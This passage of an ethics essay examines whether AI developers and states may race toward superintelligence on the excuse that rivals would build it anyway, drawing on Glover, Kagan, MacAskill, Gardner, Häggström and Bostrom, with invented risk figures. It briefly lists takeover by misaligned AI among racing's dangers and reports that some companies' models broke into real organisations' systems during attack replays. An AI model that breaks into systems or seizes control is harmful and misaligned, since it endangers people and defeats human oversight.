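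Glover's criticism of keeping one's hands clean is strong when refusing means that nineteen more people die, but it has no force when refusing would change nothing. If the engineer's replacement would do exactly what she does, she harms no one by leaving to keep her hands clean. The excuse that someone else would do the work can therefore show at most that staying is no worse than leaving. To show that she ought to stay, she would have to argue that her replacement would do more harm.

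AI developers who fear a careless rival are more like George than Jim, though they may see themselves as Jim. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while a developer can only guess what its rivals will do. The people in danger have also asked Jim to act, but most of the people a developer endangers have not asked it to build anything.

### Acts that only seem to make no difference

Some people who say they make no difference mean that they make a small one. Glover calls this an illusion of scale when the small difference would matter a great deal by itself. Saving one person from starvation is worth doing even if the famine continues. Likewise, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, though an engineer who could do so might think it too little to bother with.

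Other effects are too small for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager for the villager to notice. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm they do together. By the same principle, if 1,000 engineers together bring superintelligence forward by a year, each is responsible for about nine hours of that year.

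This is a good answer to an engineer who thinks her part is too small to matter, but it does not answer one who has a replacement waiting, because the replacement would contribute the same nine hours.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that an act can be wrong even if it probably changes nothing. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so only one in every 25 customers triggers an order. A customer who does not know her place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing farmers to raise and kill 25 more chickens, so on average she causes them to raise and kill one more.

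An AI company might grow in the same way. Suppose it starts a new project each time it hires another 25 engineers, and each project brings superintelligence 25 days closer. An engineer who joins without knowing how many others have joined brings superintelligence one day closer on average.

Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, point out that this reasoning fails if people know that the total will not stop near a threshold. A butcher has a commercial reason to match his orders to his sales, but nothing similar keeps carbon emissions close to the amount that causes some particular harm. If the total far exceeds that amount, the chance that one person's emissions make the difference may be tiny. Kagan's calculation also applies only to people who add to a total. An engineer does not add to it if someone else would otherwise take the job, because the project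 would start on the same day either way.

Glover's better answer to the scientist is that taking or refusing the job has side effects. If the scientist refused it, he could do useful research, whereas the other candidates probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. A refusal on principle might also make weapons research a little less respectable, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, the habit of deceit might spread to the rest of his life.

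Williams distrusts such arguments. He thinks the side effects are usually very uncertain, and that people sometimes accept the arguments only because they lead to the respectable conclusion. Glover admits that the side effects may not be enough when a scientist is obscure, has a large family and can find no other work. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would matter much more. Coxon was almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic, yet his warning reached a mass audience. Anthropic could hire someone else to do his research, but that wouldn't replace his testimony. Few resignations attract such attention, though, so an engineer can't count on it.

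Small acts can also start what Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, its price falls, which leads more people to sell. If several engineers refused to work on superintelligence, others might find it easier to refuse, and companies would have to pay more for less able staff. Glover warns that people usually can't tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will go. The possibility of one therefore gives the engineer some reason to leave, but she can't measure how strong that reason is.

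The excuse itself can spread in the same way. Each of the three companies can truthfully say that the other two would carry on, but this may be true only because the other two accept the same excuse. The course notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) describe the general worry that if people believed seemingly wrong acts were fine when they made no difference, they would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. One of Glover's replies is that a consequentialist could keep this belief secret, but AI companies use the excuse in public, where their competitors hear it.

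Glover rejects judging an act by what would happen if everyone did the same, because this test ignores what others will actually do. A state that relied on it might disarm alone and be destroyed. The three companies do have a strong reason to seek an agreement, since together they could remove a danger that none can remove alone. But until they have one, each still has to ask what its own withdrawal would change, rather than what would happen if all three stopped.

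### How much of the harm would happen anyway

A consequentialist should ask how much of the harm would still happen if someone refused to do the act. That depends on how likely someone else is to do it instead, how soon they would do it, and how much of the same harm they would cause.

| Who refuses | What happens next | Share of the harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer with a two-year contract | An equally productive replacement starts a week late | 99% |
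| The same engineer | The replacement starts a week late and gets 10% less done | 89% |
| One of three companies | The other two go on, each with a separate 10% chance of causing extinction | 70% |
| A state whose own system would carry a 10% risk | Its rival has a 40% chance of success and would run the same risk | 40% |
| The same state | The rival has a 40% chance of success, but its later system would be half as dangerous | 20% |

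These inputs are invented. Using them also means assuming that harm is proportional to the work an engineer does, and that only the first state to succeed matters.

Even the engineer's excuse is not quite complete, because her replacement may come from another AI company, which must then fill a post of its own. This continues until someone new enters the field or a post stays empty. If posts sometimes stay empty, her refusal slows AI development by more than a week of her work.

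If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 27.1%. If one withdraws, it falls to 19%. Each company's participation therefore adds 8.1 percentage points, or about 650 million deaths on average, though most of the danger would remain without it. In Gan's model, a similar share of the risk remains when two companies race instead of three. The excuse that others would build it anyway is complete only if the number of developers does not affect the danger. That might be true if only the first superintelligence mattered, the companies were equally careful, and one company's withdrawal did not slow the others.

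The state has the weakest excuse because its rival may never build superintelligence. Its defenders often say that the rival *might* succeed, then reason as though it *will*. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of success, and superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone whoever builds it. A state that goes ahead and builds it then accepts a 10% risk when holding back would have left a 4% risk. To argue that the rival will succeed, the state would need evidence that the rival is trying to build superintelligence, can get the chips, and would succeed without copying the state's own work.

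Delay matters too. Even if the rival succeeded a year later and killed everyone, people would have gained a year of life each, nearly eight billion years in total. Researchers could also use that year to make the rival's system safer. Leaving one engineer's post empty for a week would achieve almost none of this.

A rival that is more dangerous than the state raises the share of the risk that would remain if the state didn't build. If that share passes 100%, building first lowers the total risk, which is the break-even calculation from the case for building. The state is then claiming that building makes things better, rather than that it makes no difference, and this claim needs much more evidence.

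### Taking a harmful job because someone else would

MacAskill (2013) argues in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that replaceability can sometimes make a harmful job the better choice. He measures people's effect against what their replacements would have done. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week.

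He then imagines that she takes a well-paid job with a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. Another engineer would otherwise have done the job and caused about as much pollution. Her taking the job makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off.

MacAskill limits the argument to two cases. In the first, nobody is worse off than they would be if the replacement did the job. In the second, the harm is an unintended side effect, and the worker either does less harm than her replacement would or does enough good to clearly outweigh the harm. Causing 100 deaths to save 101 people would not qualify. He also excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as those of a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

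AI development meets one of these conditions more easily than many harmful industries. A new trader may change which people lose money, even if the total loss stays the same. Extinction would kill everyone, so an engineer who takes another's place cannot shift the harm from one group to another, and nobody is worse off if she doesn't raise the risk.

But there is reason to think she would raise it. MacAskill expects the person a charity hires to do slightly more good than the runner-up would, because the charity tries to hire the best candidate. By the same reasoning, the person an AI company hires will probably speed up its work slightly more than the runner-up would. If that work is dangerous, her talent makes her more harmful than the runner-up unless she is also more careful.

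The argument also depends on there being a fixed number of positions, so it fits companies and states poorly. An engineer who accepts a job keeps another applicant from having it, but a company that enters the race adds a competitor without forcing one out, and may make the others hurry. A state can more plausibly claim to be taking a rival's place if the first superintelligence will decide everything, but only if the rival would have built one.

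### Responsibility without making a difference

Kagan and MacAskill focus on what an act changes. Others think people can be responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, considers an arms dealer who says, "If I don't do it, somebody else will." The dealer may be right that the number of arms sales would be the same without him. But some of those sales are his, and he has to answer for them. He has made his own sales and prevented some by his competitors, and Gardner denies that he can simply subtract one from the other.

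The competitors' sales can still help justify the dealer's, but only if he sold arms *in order to* prevent theirs. Gardner finds the excuse lame because the dealer obviously had no such aim and wanted the money.

Gardner thinks that people should sometimes do harm themselves to prevent others from doing more. If kidnappers truthfully threaten to torture a hundred people unless their captive tortures one, he thinks the captive should do it. He also thinks that people can be accomplices to a wrong only if they contribute to it, so someone whose help has no effect is not an accomplice. But someone who lends a burglar tools can be one if the tools help, even if the burglar could have got in without them.

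If building superintelligence now is wrong, on Gardner's view the engineer has something to justify as soon as her work contributes to it, even if many others would take her job. He is inclined to consider her justification before deciding whether she is an accomplice. She can defend herself by saying that she took the job to keep out someone more reckless, but only if that was one of her reasons. The company and the state have to justify their own projects in the same way. Amodei gives a reason of the right kind when he says that others would build powerful AI anyway if Anthropic stepped aside. Marks named commercial pressure as another reason companies keep going, and on Gardner's view, what rivals would have done does not help justify acting for that reason.

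A consequentialist can object that motives do not affect the danger. If a greedy company makes extinction less likely, people have reason to want it to keep building. This seems right about what the company should do today, but motives help predict what it will do later. A company that builds only to beat a careless rival should slow down when that rival does, while one that builds for profit may speed up.

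Barry and Øverland consider harms that philosophers call overdetermined, where more people contribute than are needed. In one example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people, including Tom, each shovel a load of garden waste into the lake, and the water rises and drowns him. If it took all 51 loads, Tom could have saved Robinson by not adding his. If 40 were enough, Robinson would have died anyway, and a sceptic would say that Tom had no reason to hold back.

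Barry and Øverland offer an alternative to the sceptic's view without trying to refute it. On their view, Tom's reason to hold back is stronger the worse the harm is and the more likely he is to be among those who actually cause it. With 40 loads needed and 51 thrown in, that chance is 40 in 51, or 78%. His reason is weaker because Robinson will die anyway, but he still has it. Tom may add his waste if he must do so to save someone's life, but not to tidy a garden.

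Barry and Øverland support this with a judgement about self-defence. If Robinson could save himself only by imposing a heavy cost on the people with shovels, it seems that he would be permitted to impose a greater cost on them than on an innocent passer-by. This is hard for the sceptic to explain if none of them had a duty to stop. If Barry and Øverland are right, a government may make all three AI companies bear the cost of a halt, even if none of them would have achieved anything by withdrawing alone.

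Suppose each of the three companies' systems would certainly kill everyone, and whichever is finished first does so. Each company then has a one in three chance of being the killer. If one company withdrew, it would save nobody, but a one in three chance of killing eight billion people is a strong reason to stop, even if it is somewhat weaker because they would die anyway. Profit is trivial by comparison. Barry and Øverland also think Tom should share what he gains with Robinson's relatives, but after extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

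The danger from AI is probably less overdetermined than that. Suppose three companies each build a system with an independent 10% risk of killing everyone. If one company's system would kill everyone, there is an 81% chance that neither of the others would. In that case the company is like Tom when all 51 loads were needed, because without it the victims would have lived. Even if someone else would have built superintelligence, it doesn't follow that their system would have killed everyone, as the company's excuse requires. The excuse is stronger if the systems share the same flaws, as they might if the companies used similar training methods.

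Overdetermination gives the state even less of an excuse. If its rival would have failed, only the state's own project could have done the harm. The engineer's case is closest to that of Tom with his surplus load, because her employer would have built much the same system without her. On this view she still has a reason to leave, whose strength depends on how likely her work is to form part of a fatal system.

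### Being better than the replacement

Someone who expects to be replaced by a worse person has a different defence from someone who expects an equal replacement. George could take the weapons job and do it with less enthusiasm than his rival would. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for staying, although leaving would have made him less complicit.

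Schindler did less of the harmful work than his replacement would have. A frontier AI company can't do the same, because it stays at the frontier only by building models about as capable as its rivals'. It has to be better than its replacement in some other way, such as by taking more precautions or making its competitors take them.

A developer that wants to use this defence honestly must identify its likely replacement, which may not be the worst one it can imagine. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its staff might have joined OpenAI, but others might have gone to universities, and some of its investors might have invested outside AI. The engineer should likewise compare herself with the applicants her employer would probably choose.

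The developer also needs evidence that it is safer in practice. Outsiders could give several companies' models the same tests, and compare how quickly each company notices problems and what it gives up to fix them. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of its attacks, but both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into real organisations' systems. Even a clear safety advantage would have to outweigh any extra haste the company causes among its rivals.

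A good record also may not last. MacAskill takes seriously the worry that a well-meaning person in a lucrative job will adopt her colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests that she announce her plan to donate, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing, or sign a legally binding deed. An AI company could similarly bind itself to precautions that it could not drop under pressure. Anthropic's safety policy is public, but the company can rewrite it, and did so in February 2026.

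The state faces the hardest task, because it must show both that its rival would be worse and that its rival is likely to succeed. It must also keep checking that both are still true. Once the United States knew that Germany had no serious atomic project, fear of a German bomb could no longer justify building an American one.

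## Whether anyone may expose everyone to a risk of extinction to stop a rival

Suppose a state can show that its rival would be more dangerous than itself and will probably succeed. Its own project would still threaten people who have no part in the contest. A farmer in Peru is not building superintelligence and may not care which great power does. The moral objection to racing concerns what the state owes to people like her:

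1. Building superintelligence in a race exposes everyone to a risk of death.
2. Most of these people have not consented to it.
3. Imposing such a risk without consent violates people's rights, and a rival's possible wrongdoing does not cancel those rights.
4. Only a lesser-evil justification could override the rights. Racing would have to prevent a much greater harm that was otherwise very likely, and there would have to be no better way to prevent it.
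5. Racing does not meet these conditions.
6. So racing is wrong, even for a state that has good reason to fear its rival.

The claim that a rival's conduct leaves other people's rights intact applies a familiar limit on self-defence. A police officer may shoot a gunman who is about to fire, because the gunman has given up his protection against force by threatening others. The officer still may not throw a grenade into the crowd around him, who have threatened no one.

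### When people may endanger one another

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two members of his family. Any sane passenger would refuse. An AI company offers far larger benefits, but it endangers eight billion people without knowing the odds and, unlike the driver, without asking them first.

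Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we endanger others without their consent all the time. For example, we might run someone over on the way to work or give them the flu. He argues that an act therefore isn't wrong merely because it risks other people's lives, and that anyone who starts discussing how large a risk is too large has accepted consequentialism.

His example is better than it first looks. About 40,000 of roughly 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, which is one in 8,500, or roughly 1% over a lifetime. An American who accepts this risk accepts about the same personal risk of death as a 1% chance of extinction would carry.

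But people accept the risk from traffic on certain terms. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people who face the danger also use the roads, elected governments set the speed limits, and drivers must pass a test and carry insurance. An AI race is more like two drivers racing each other through a town. The law forbids that although it permits driving, and neither driver can excuse himself by saying that the other was racing too.

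Decker is also wrong that discussing numbers makes someone a consequentialist. A person can believe in a right against dangerous treatment and think that a one-in-a-billion risk is too small to violate it.

He also argues that extinction only brings forward deaths that were going to happen anyway. But so does every murder, and a killer who takes 40 years of life from each victim still takes something valuable. Killing everyone at once does not reduce that loss.

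Some risks of extinction are plainly acceptable. Häggström would not object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰, which he thinks is less than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street. A new model with a one-in-a-million risk would kill 8,000 people on average, but he hesitates to condemn it for that alone, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, since AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter".

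Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. Anyone defending the race to build advanced AI therefore has to justify its total risk.

### Whether the public has consented

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent, but requiring consent from every person on earth would let any one person veto almost any large project. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests "a solid majority of the world's population" as a reasonable minimum for building superintelligence.

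Polls suggest that racing would not get such a majority in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in October, while 8% thought development was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half, or slightly fewer, said this about competing with China. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed.

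*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. But in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial*, 72% rated the importance of that leadership at six or more out of ten. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

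These answers are good evidence against the claim that the public has accepted a race, but they don't show that people refuse every risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but someone can be concerned about a danger and still accept a small amount of it. Even a favourable poll would not be consent. To consent, people would need to know roughly what the danger was, agree to it specifically, and be able to refuse with some effect. Telling a pollster that AI is moving at about the right speed meets none of these conditions. Americans are also only about 4% of the people at risk.

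An elected legislature that voted to race after an open debate would have a better claim than a company to speak for its citizens, but it still could not consent for people in other countries.

### The lesser-evil test

Without consent, the state has to argue that racing is the lesser evil. The harm prevented must be more than slightly greater than the harm imposed. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others with that patient's organs, though many would allow killing one innocent person to save a million. Philosophers disagree about how much greater the harm prevented must be, so suppose that it must be at least five times as great.

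In the earlier example, the state's risk of extinction is 10%, its rival's is 20%, and a rival's safe victory is one-fifth as bad as extinction. If the rival is certain to succeed, the expected loss is 0.36 from holding back and 0.10 from building. The state then prevents 3.6 times the harm it imposes, which is short of five. If the rival has a 40% chance of success, the ratio falls to 1.4.

A defender of racing can reply that this standard is too strict. The surgeon harms one person to help others, but the rival would also endanger everyone whom the state endangers. If racing lowers each person's total risk, it resembles emergency surgery on an unconscious patient, who hasn't consented but has a better chance with the operation than without it. In that case I would expect most people to want the state to race, and the objection from rights loses most of its force.

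However, racing may help some people and harm others. If the rival has a 40% chance of succeeding, building first raises the risk of extinction from 8% to 10%. An American who dreads Chinese domination might accept the extra two percentage points. The farmer in Peru may expect to live under somebody else's superintelligence either way, so for her the race only raises the chance of death. The state is then endangering her to protect others from domination, so the strict standard applies.

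Racing also exposes people to dangers other than loss of control. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five dangers that racing would increase: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, a war to stop a rival's project, a collapse after many smaller shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. They call a danger catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. The five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

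They also think that racing may be warranted if an opponent is certain to race, but that no opponent is certain to, partly because each side's conduct affects the other's. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar point about companies that might mistreat digital copies of human minds to keep up with competitors. A state that helped start a race can still be in real danger, but it is partly responsible for that danger and so has an especially strong duty to look for a way out.

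### Whether domination would be as bad as extinction

These results depend heavily on valuing a rival's safe victory at one-fifth. If permanent domination is as bad as extinction, a state with a 10% risk of causing extinction does less expected harm by building whenever its rival has more than a 10% chance of success.

For the people now alive, domination by a rival would usually be much less bad than extinction. Most people who live under terrible governments still want to live. They have families and friendships, and they can hope for something better. Few would be grateful to a foreign power that risked their lives to free them. Past dictatorships have also ended, often within a generation.

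The case for treating domination by a rival as equally bad as extinction depends on the domination being permanent. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe, and if it kept billions of people in misery, it could be worse than extinction. So domination by a rival could be much less bad than extinction or worse than it, depending on how long it lasts and how the ruler behaves.

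Anyone who assumes the worst about a rival's victory has to consider that their own state's victory could end just as badly. Suppose building carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a safe victory by the state has a 10% chance of ending in an equally permanent dictatorship. The state's chance of causing one disaster or the other is then 19%, so building does less expected harm only if the rival's chance of success exceeds 19%, rather than 10%.

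Philosophers argued about a similar choice during the Cold War, when Western governments threatened to kill millions of civilians to deter the Soviet Union. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed leaders to override the rights of innocent people in a "supreme emergency", a danger that is both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. He thought Britain faced one when it stood almost alone against Hitler, and that this could excuse bombing German cities early in the war, but not the later raids, when Britain had other ways to win. He reluctantly applied the same exception to nuclear deterrence, but held that governments must keep looking for a way to stop relying on it.

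By Walzer's standard, the case for racing is weak today. A world ruled forever by a dictator's machines might be horrifying enough to meet that standard, but nobody has shown that one is imminent, and China does not appear to be racing for superintelligence. Britain bombed some people to save a community that would survive the bombing, whereas a state that risks extinction may destroy the community it is trying to save, along with every other.

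Gregory Kavka's work is more useful to people who want to race. In "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980), he considered a choice between two disasters whose probabilities nobody can estimate well, and proposed choosing the option that makes a disaster of either kind least likely. If nuclear war is less likely under deterrence than Soviet domination would be after disarmament, his rule favours deterrence, even though nuclear war would be worse. In Katzke and Futerman's example, which has the same structure, building carries a 10% chance of disaster and holding back carries 20%, so the rule favours building.

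But Kavka meant the rule for disasters of roughly comparable size. If 18 of the 20 points are the chance of domination and two are the chance of extinction, a fivefold increase in the chance of extinction counts as an improvement under the rule. Jeff McMahan gave a reason to resist that conclusion in "Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations" (1986), where he counted the loss of everyone who might have lived later as a further reason against policies that risk extinction. McMahan did not think the ban on threatening innocent people was absolute, so the disagreement is largely about how much worse extinction would be.

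Nuclear deterrence is also easier to justify than an AI race, because a government that deters successfully never uses its weapons. To win an AI race, a government has to finish the system and switch it on, so it runs the risk of extinction even if everything goes to plan.

### What the Manhattan Project's scientists would risk

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who led much of the early research. The Allies believed they were racing Germany for the bomb, and Hitler held most of Europe. At the time, Compton thought Nazi slavery would be better than the end of humanity, though he recorded this view only in his 1956 memoir.

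He would have accepted a small enough risk. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the risk were above about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people then alive, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths. A 10% risk of extinction from AI is more than 30,000 times as high.

The precedent has weaknesses. Both accounts date from more than a decade after the decision. Hans Bethe, who had quickly found errors in Teller's reasoning, later denied that there had ever been such a probability. Because the calculations were reassuring, nobody had to choose between a victory for Hitler and the risk. Compton's view shows how one informed person weighed those two evils when the enemy was as bad as any in history, but it doesn't show that he would have acted on it.

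Häggström draws a darker lesson from a report by Teller and two colleagues, who found ignition very unlikely but ended by writing that the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". In his telling, the project went ahead despite this doubt. But the report appeared in 1946, a year after the first test, so it is uncertain evidence of what the decision-makers believed beforehand. The physicists also had a specific reaction to calculate, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory for showing that a superintelligence is safe before they build it.

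Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its effort. Almost all his colleagues stayed, although fear of a German bomb had brought many of them to the project too. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled that the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, while others wanted to end the war with Japan or feared for their careers. A state that races for the sake of safety should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop.

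### What people now alive could gain

The objection so far gives little weight to the benefits of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

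He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk of extinction, which holds for any risk below 97%.

The figure is much lower if the medical gains are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%. It would also differ between people, with a limit of 77% for someone with six years left and 22% for a child with 70. Most people do not value years in this simple way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once.

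He also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In his basic model, a society that wants to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the risk is falling. His formula gives these waiting times:

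| Risk of extinction if launched now | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10% | No wait | 5 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |

If the risk of extinction is 50%, people who care only about their own survival should want to delay advanced AI by several years. But if the risk is 10% and safety research is slow, they should want no delay, because more of them would die waiting than the delay would save. This is a serious challenge to the view that a 10% risk is obviously intolerable.

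Bostrom's argument supports building superintelligence, but not necessarily racing to build it. His model counts against a race that raises the risk or leaves no time for the last safety checks. He favours moving quickly until a system is ready and then being prepared to pause, because researchers could learn most from the finished system.

He also leaves out future generations and draws no policy conclusion. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not endorse this focus on existing people all things considered. Including future people would usually favour much longer delays, because they would lose everything through extinction but little through a delay.

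Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, an omission the surgery analogy makes conspicuous. A surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation would help. Decker thinks people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Perhaps they would, but that is a reason to ask them. The medical benefits still matter to the moral argument. If nearly everyone stood to gain and a fair public process approved the risk, building advanced AI could meet Hansson's standard, while racing to build it in secret could not.

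### Whether AI could carry on what matters

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, questions whether the loss of humanity's future is as large as people assume. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing of value behind, but AI systems that replaced us might build a civilisation across the galaxy, and if they had experiences, their lives could matter as much as ours. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which an impartial utilitarian would not share. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but thinks people who believe the risk is fairly low have personal reasons to want AI sooner.

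AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues against utilitarian reasoning that could justify risking extinction. If machines could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than humans can, a strict utilitarian might have to favour giving them everything. The essay warns that people with such views are influential at AI companies, and that some may consider a universe full of blissful machines worth the risk of extinction.

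The essay is more convincing about what utilitarianism could imply than about what people at these companies would do. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one man's impression. Much of its other evidence is marriages, shared houses and links to the effective altruism movement, though many people in that movement have spent years trying to prevent extinction. The essay's better point is that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future because of a philosophy that most people reject.

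Yudkowsky and Soares answer arguments like Barnett's without assuming that only humans matter. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they hope that humanity will one day create new kinds of minds. But they doubt that a superintelligence built in haste would be conscious, or that a conscious one would want to fill the universe with flourishing lives. Such a superintelligence might use every star for a purpose that nobody enjoys, not even itself, and destroy any alien civilisation it met.

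Barnett can reply that nobody knows this, and that AI civilisation might turn out better than ours. But if we can't tell, we have a reason to find out before doing something irreversible. Even if the successors would be wonderful, that would only make extinction less bad for the universe. It would not permit anyone to kill the present inhabitants to make room, just as a couple may not kill their neighbours to raise a happier family in the house.

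### The right to life in international law

International law already has a test close to the lesser-evil test. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary" deprivation of life. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) explain in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the UN committee monitoring the treaty considers a killing arbitrary if it has no basis in law, is disproportionate to its aim, or is unnecessary because less harmful means are available. They argue that human extinction would be disproportionate to any aim, including national defence.

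Human rights law binds states rather than companies, but it requires states to protect people from companies. The committee says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the committee considered threats from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage that activities on their territory cause abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must regulate AI now, despite the scientific uncertainty. If they are right, the farmer in Peru has a claim against the United States and China as well as against Peru.

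They are extending principles that courts and committees developed mainly for pollution, climate change and industrial accidents. They cite no ruling that applies those principles to extinction from AI, and they admit that their strongest proposal, making developers prove their products safe, lacks sufficient international support. A state racing to build AI could also invoke the right to life, arguing that it must protect its people from a rival's AI. It would then have to show that no less harmful means were available, which is the same difficulty it faces in the moral argument.

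### The objection at four levels of risk

The table applies the objection to a state whose system carries various risks of extinction. Every row uses the same invented inputs: the rival has a 40% chance of success if the state holds back, the rival's system is twice as dangerous as the state's, and a rival victory without extinction is one-fifth as bad as extinction.

| Risk if the state builds | Average number of deaths | Extinction risk if it holds back | Harm prevented, as a multiple of harm imposed |
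|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 40% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 800 million | 8% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.8% | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 0.008% | 801 |

If the risk of extinction is 50%, every version of the objection to racing holds. A state that races violates people's rights and also does more harm than it prevents. Bostrom's formula gives even someone who ignores consent and future generations a reason to wait.

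At 10%, a pure consequentialist might allow the state to build, since building prevents 1.4 times as much harm as it imposes. The objection from rights still holds, because that ratio is far below five. The state would also add two percentage points to everyone's risk of extinction, or 160 million expected deaths, to spare some people from domination.

**At 1%**, the state passes the fivefold test, but almost entirely because domination by a rival is counted as one-fifth as bad as extinction. If it were one-twentieth as bad, the ratio would fall to 2.8 and the state would fail. The objection to the state therefore depends on how bad and how likely domination is, and on whether there is another way to prevent it. The objection remains strong against a private company, which has no authority to impose 80 million expected deaths for any purpose.

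If the risk of extinction is 0.01%, each person faces about as much danger as an American does from ten months of traffic. The state would pass the fivefold test if its rival had even a 0.3% chance of success. Someone who still objects on principle to any risk of extinction without consent would probably have to oppose much research on dangerous viruses too. They could still reasonably demand the safeguards that people expect from airlines and nuclear power stations, such as public rules, independent inspectors and evidence that the risk is as low as the builder says.

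Nobody can currently supply that evidence for superintelligence. Häggström thinks developers should have to supply it, because they create the danger. A government that considered all four levels equally likely would have to act on their average, about 15%. At that level, with the table's other assumptions, the government would prevent only about 1.2 times as much harm as it imposed.

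## Choices other than racing or giving way

Racing can be the lesser evil only if there is no less harmful way to deal with a dangerous rival. A developer can slow down alone, promise to stop if others do, or support a law that slows every company in its country. Governments can negotiate a ban or threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Like racing, any of these options may fail. Defenders of racing usually compare only two outcomes, one where the developer builds superintelligence and one where the rival does.

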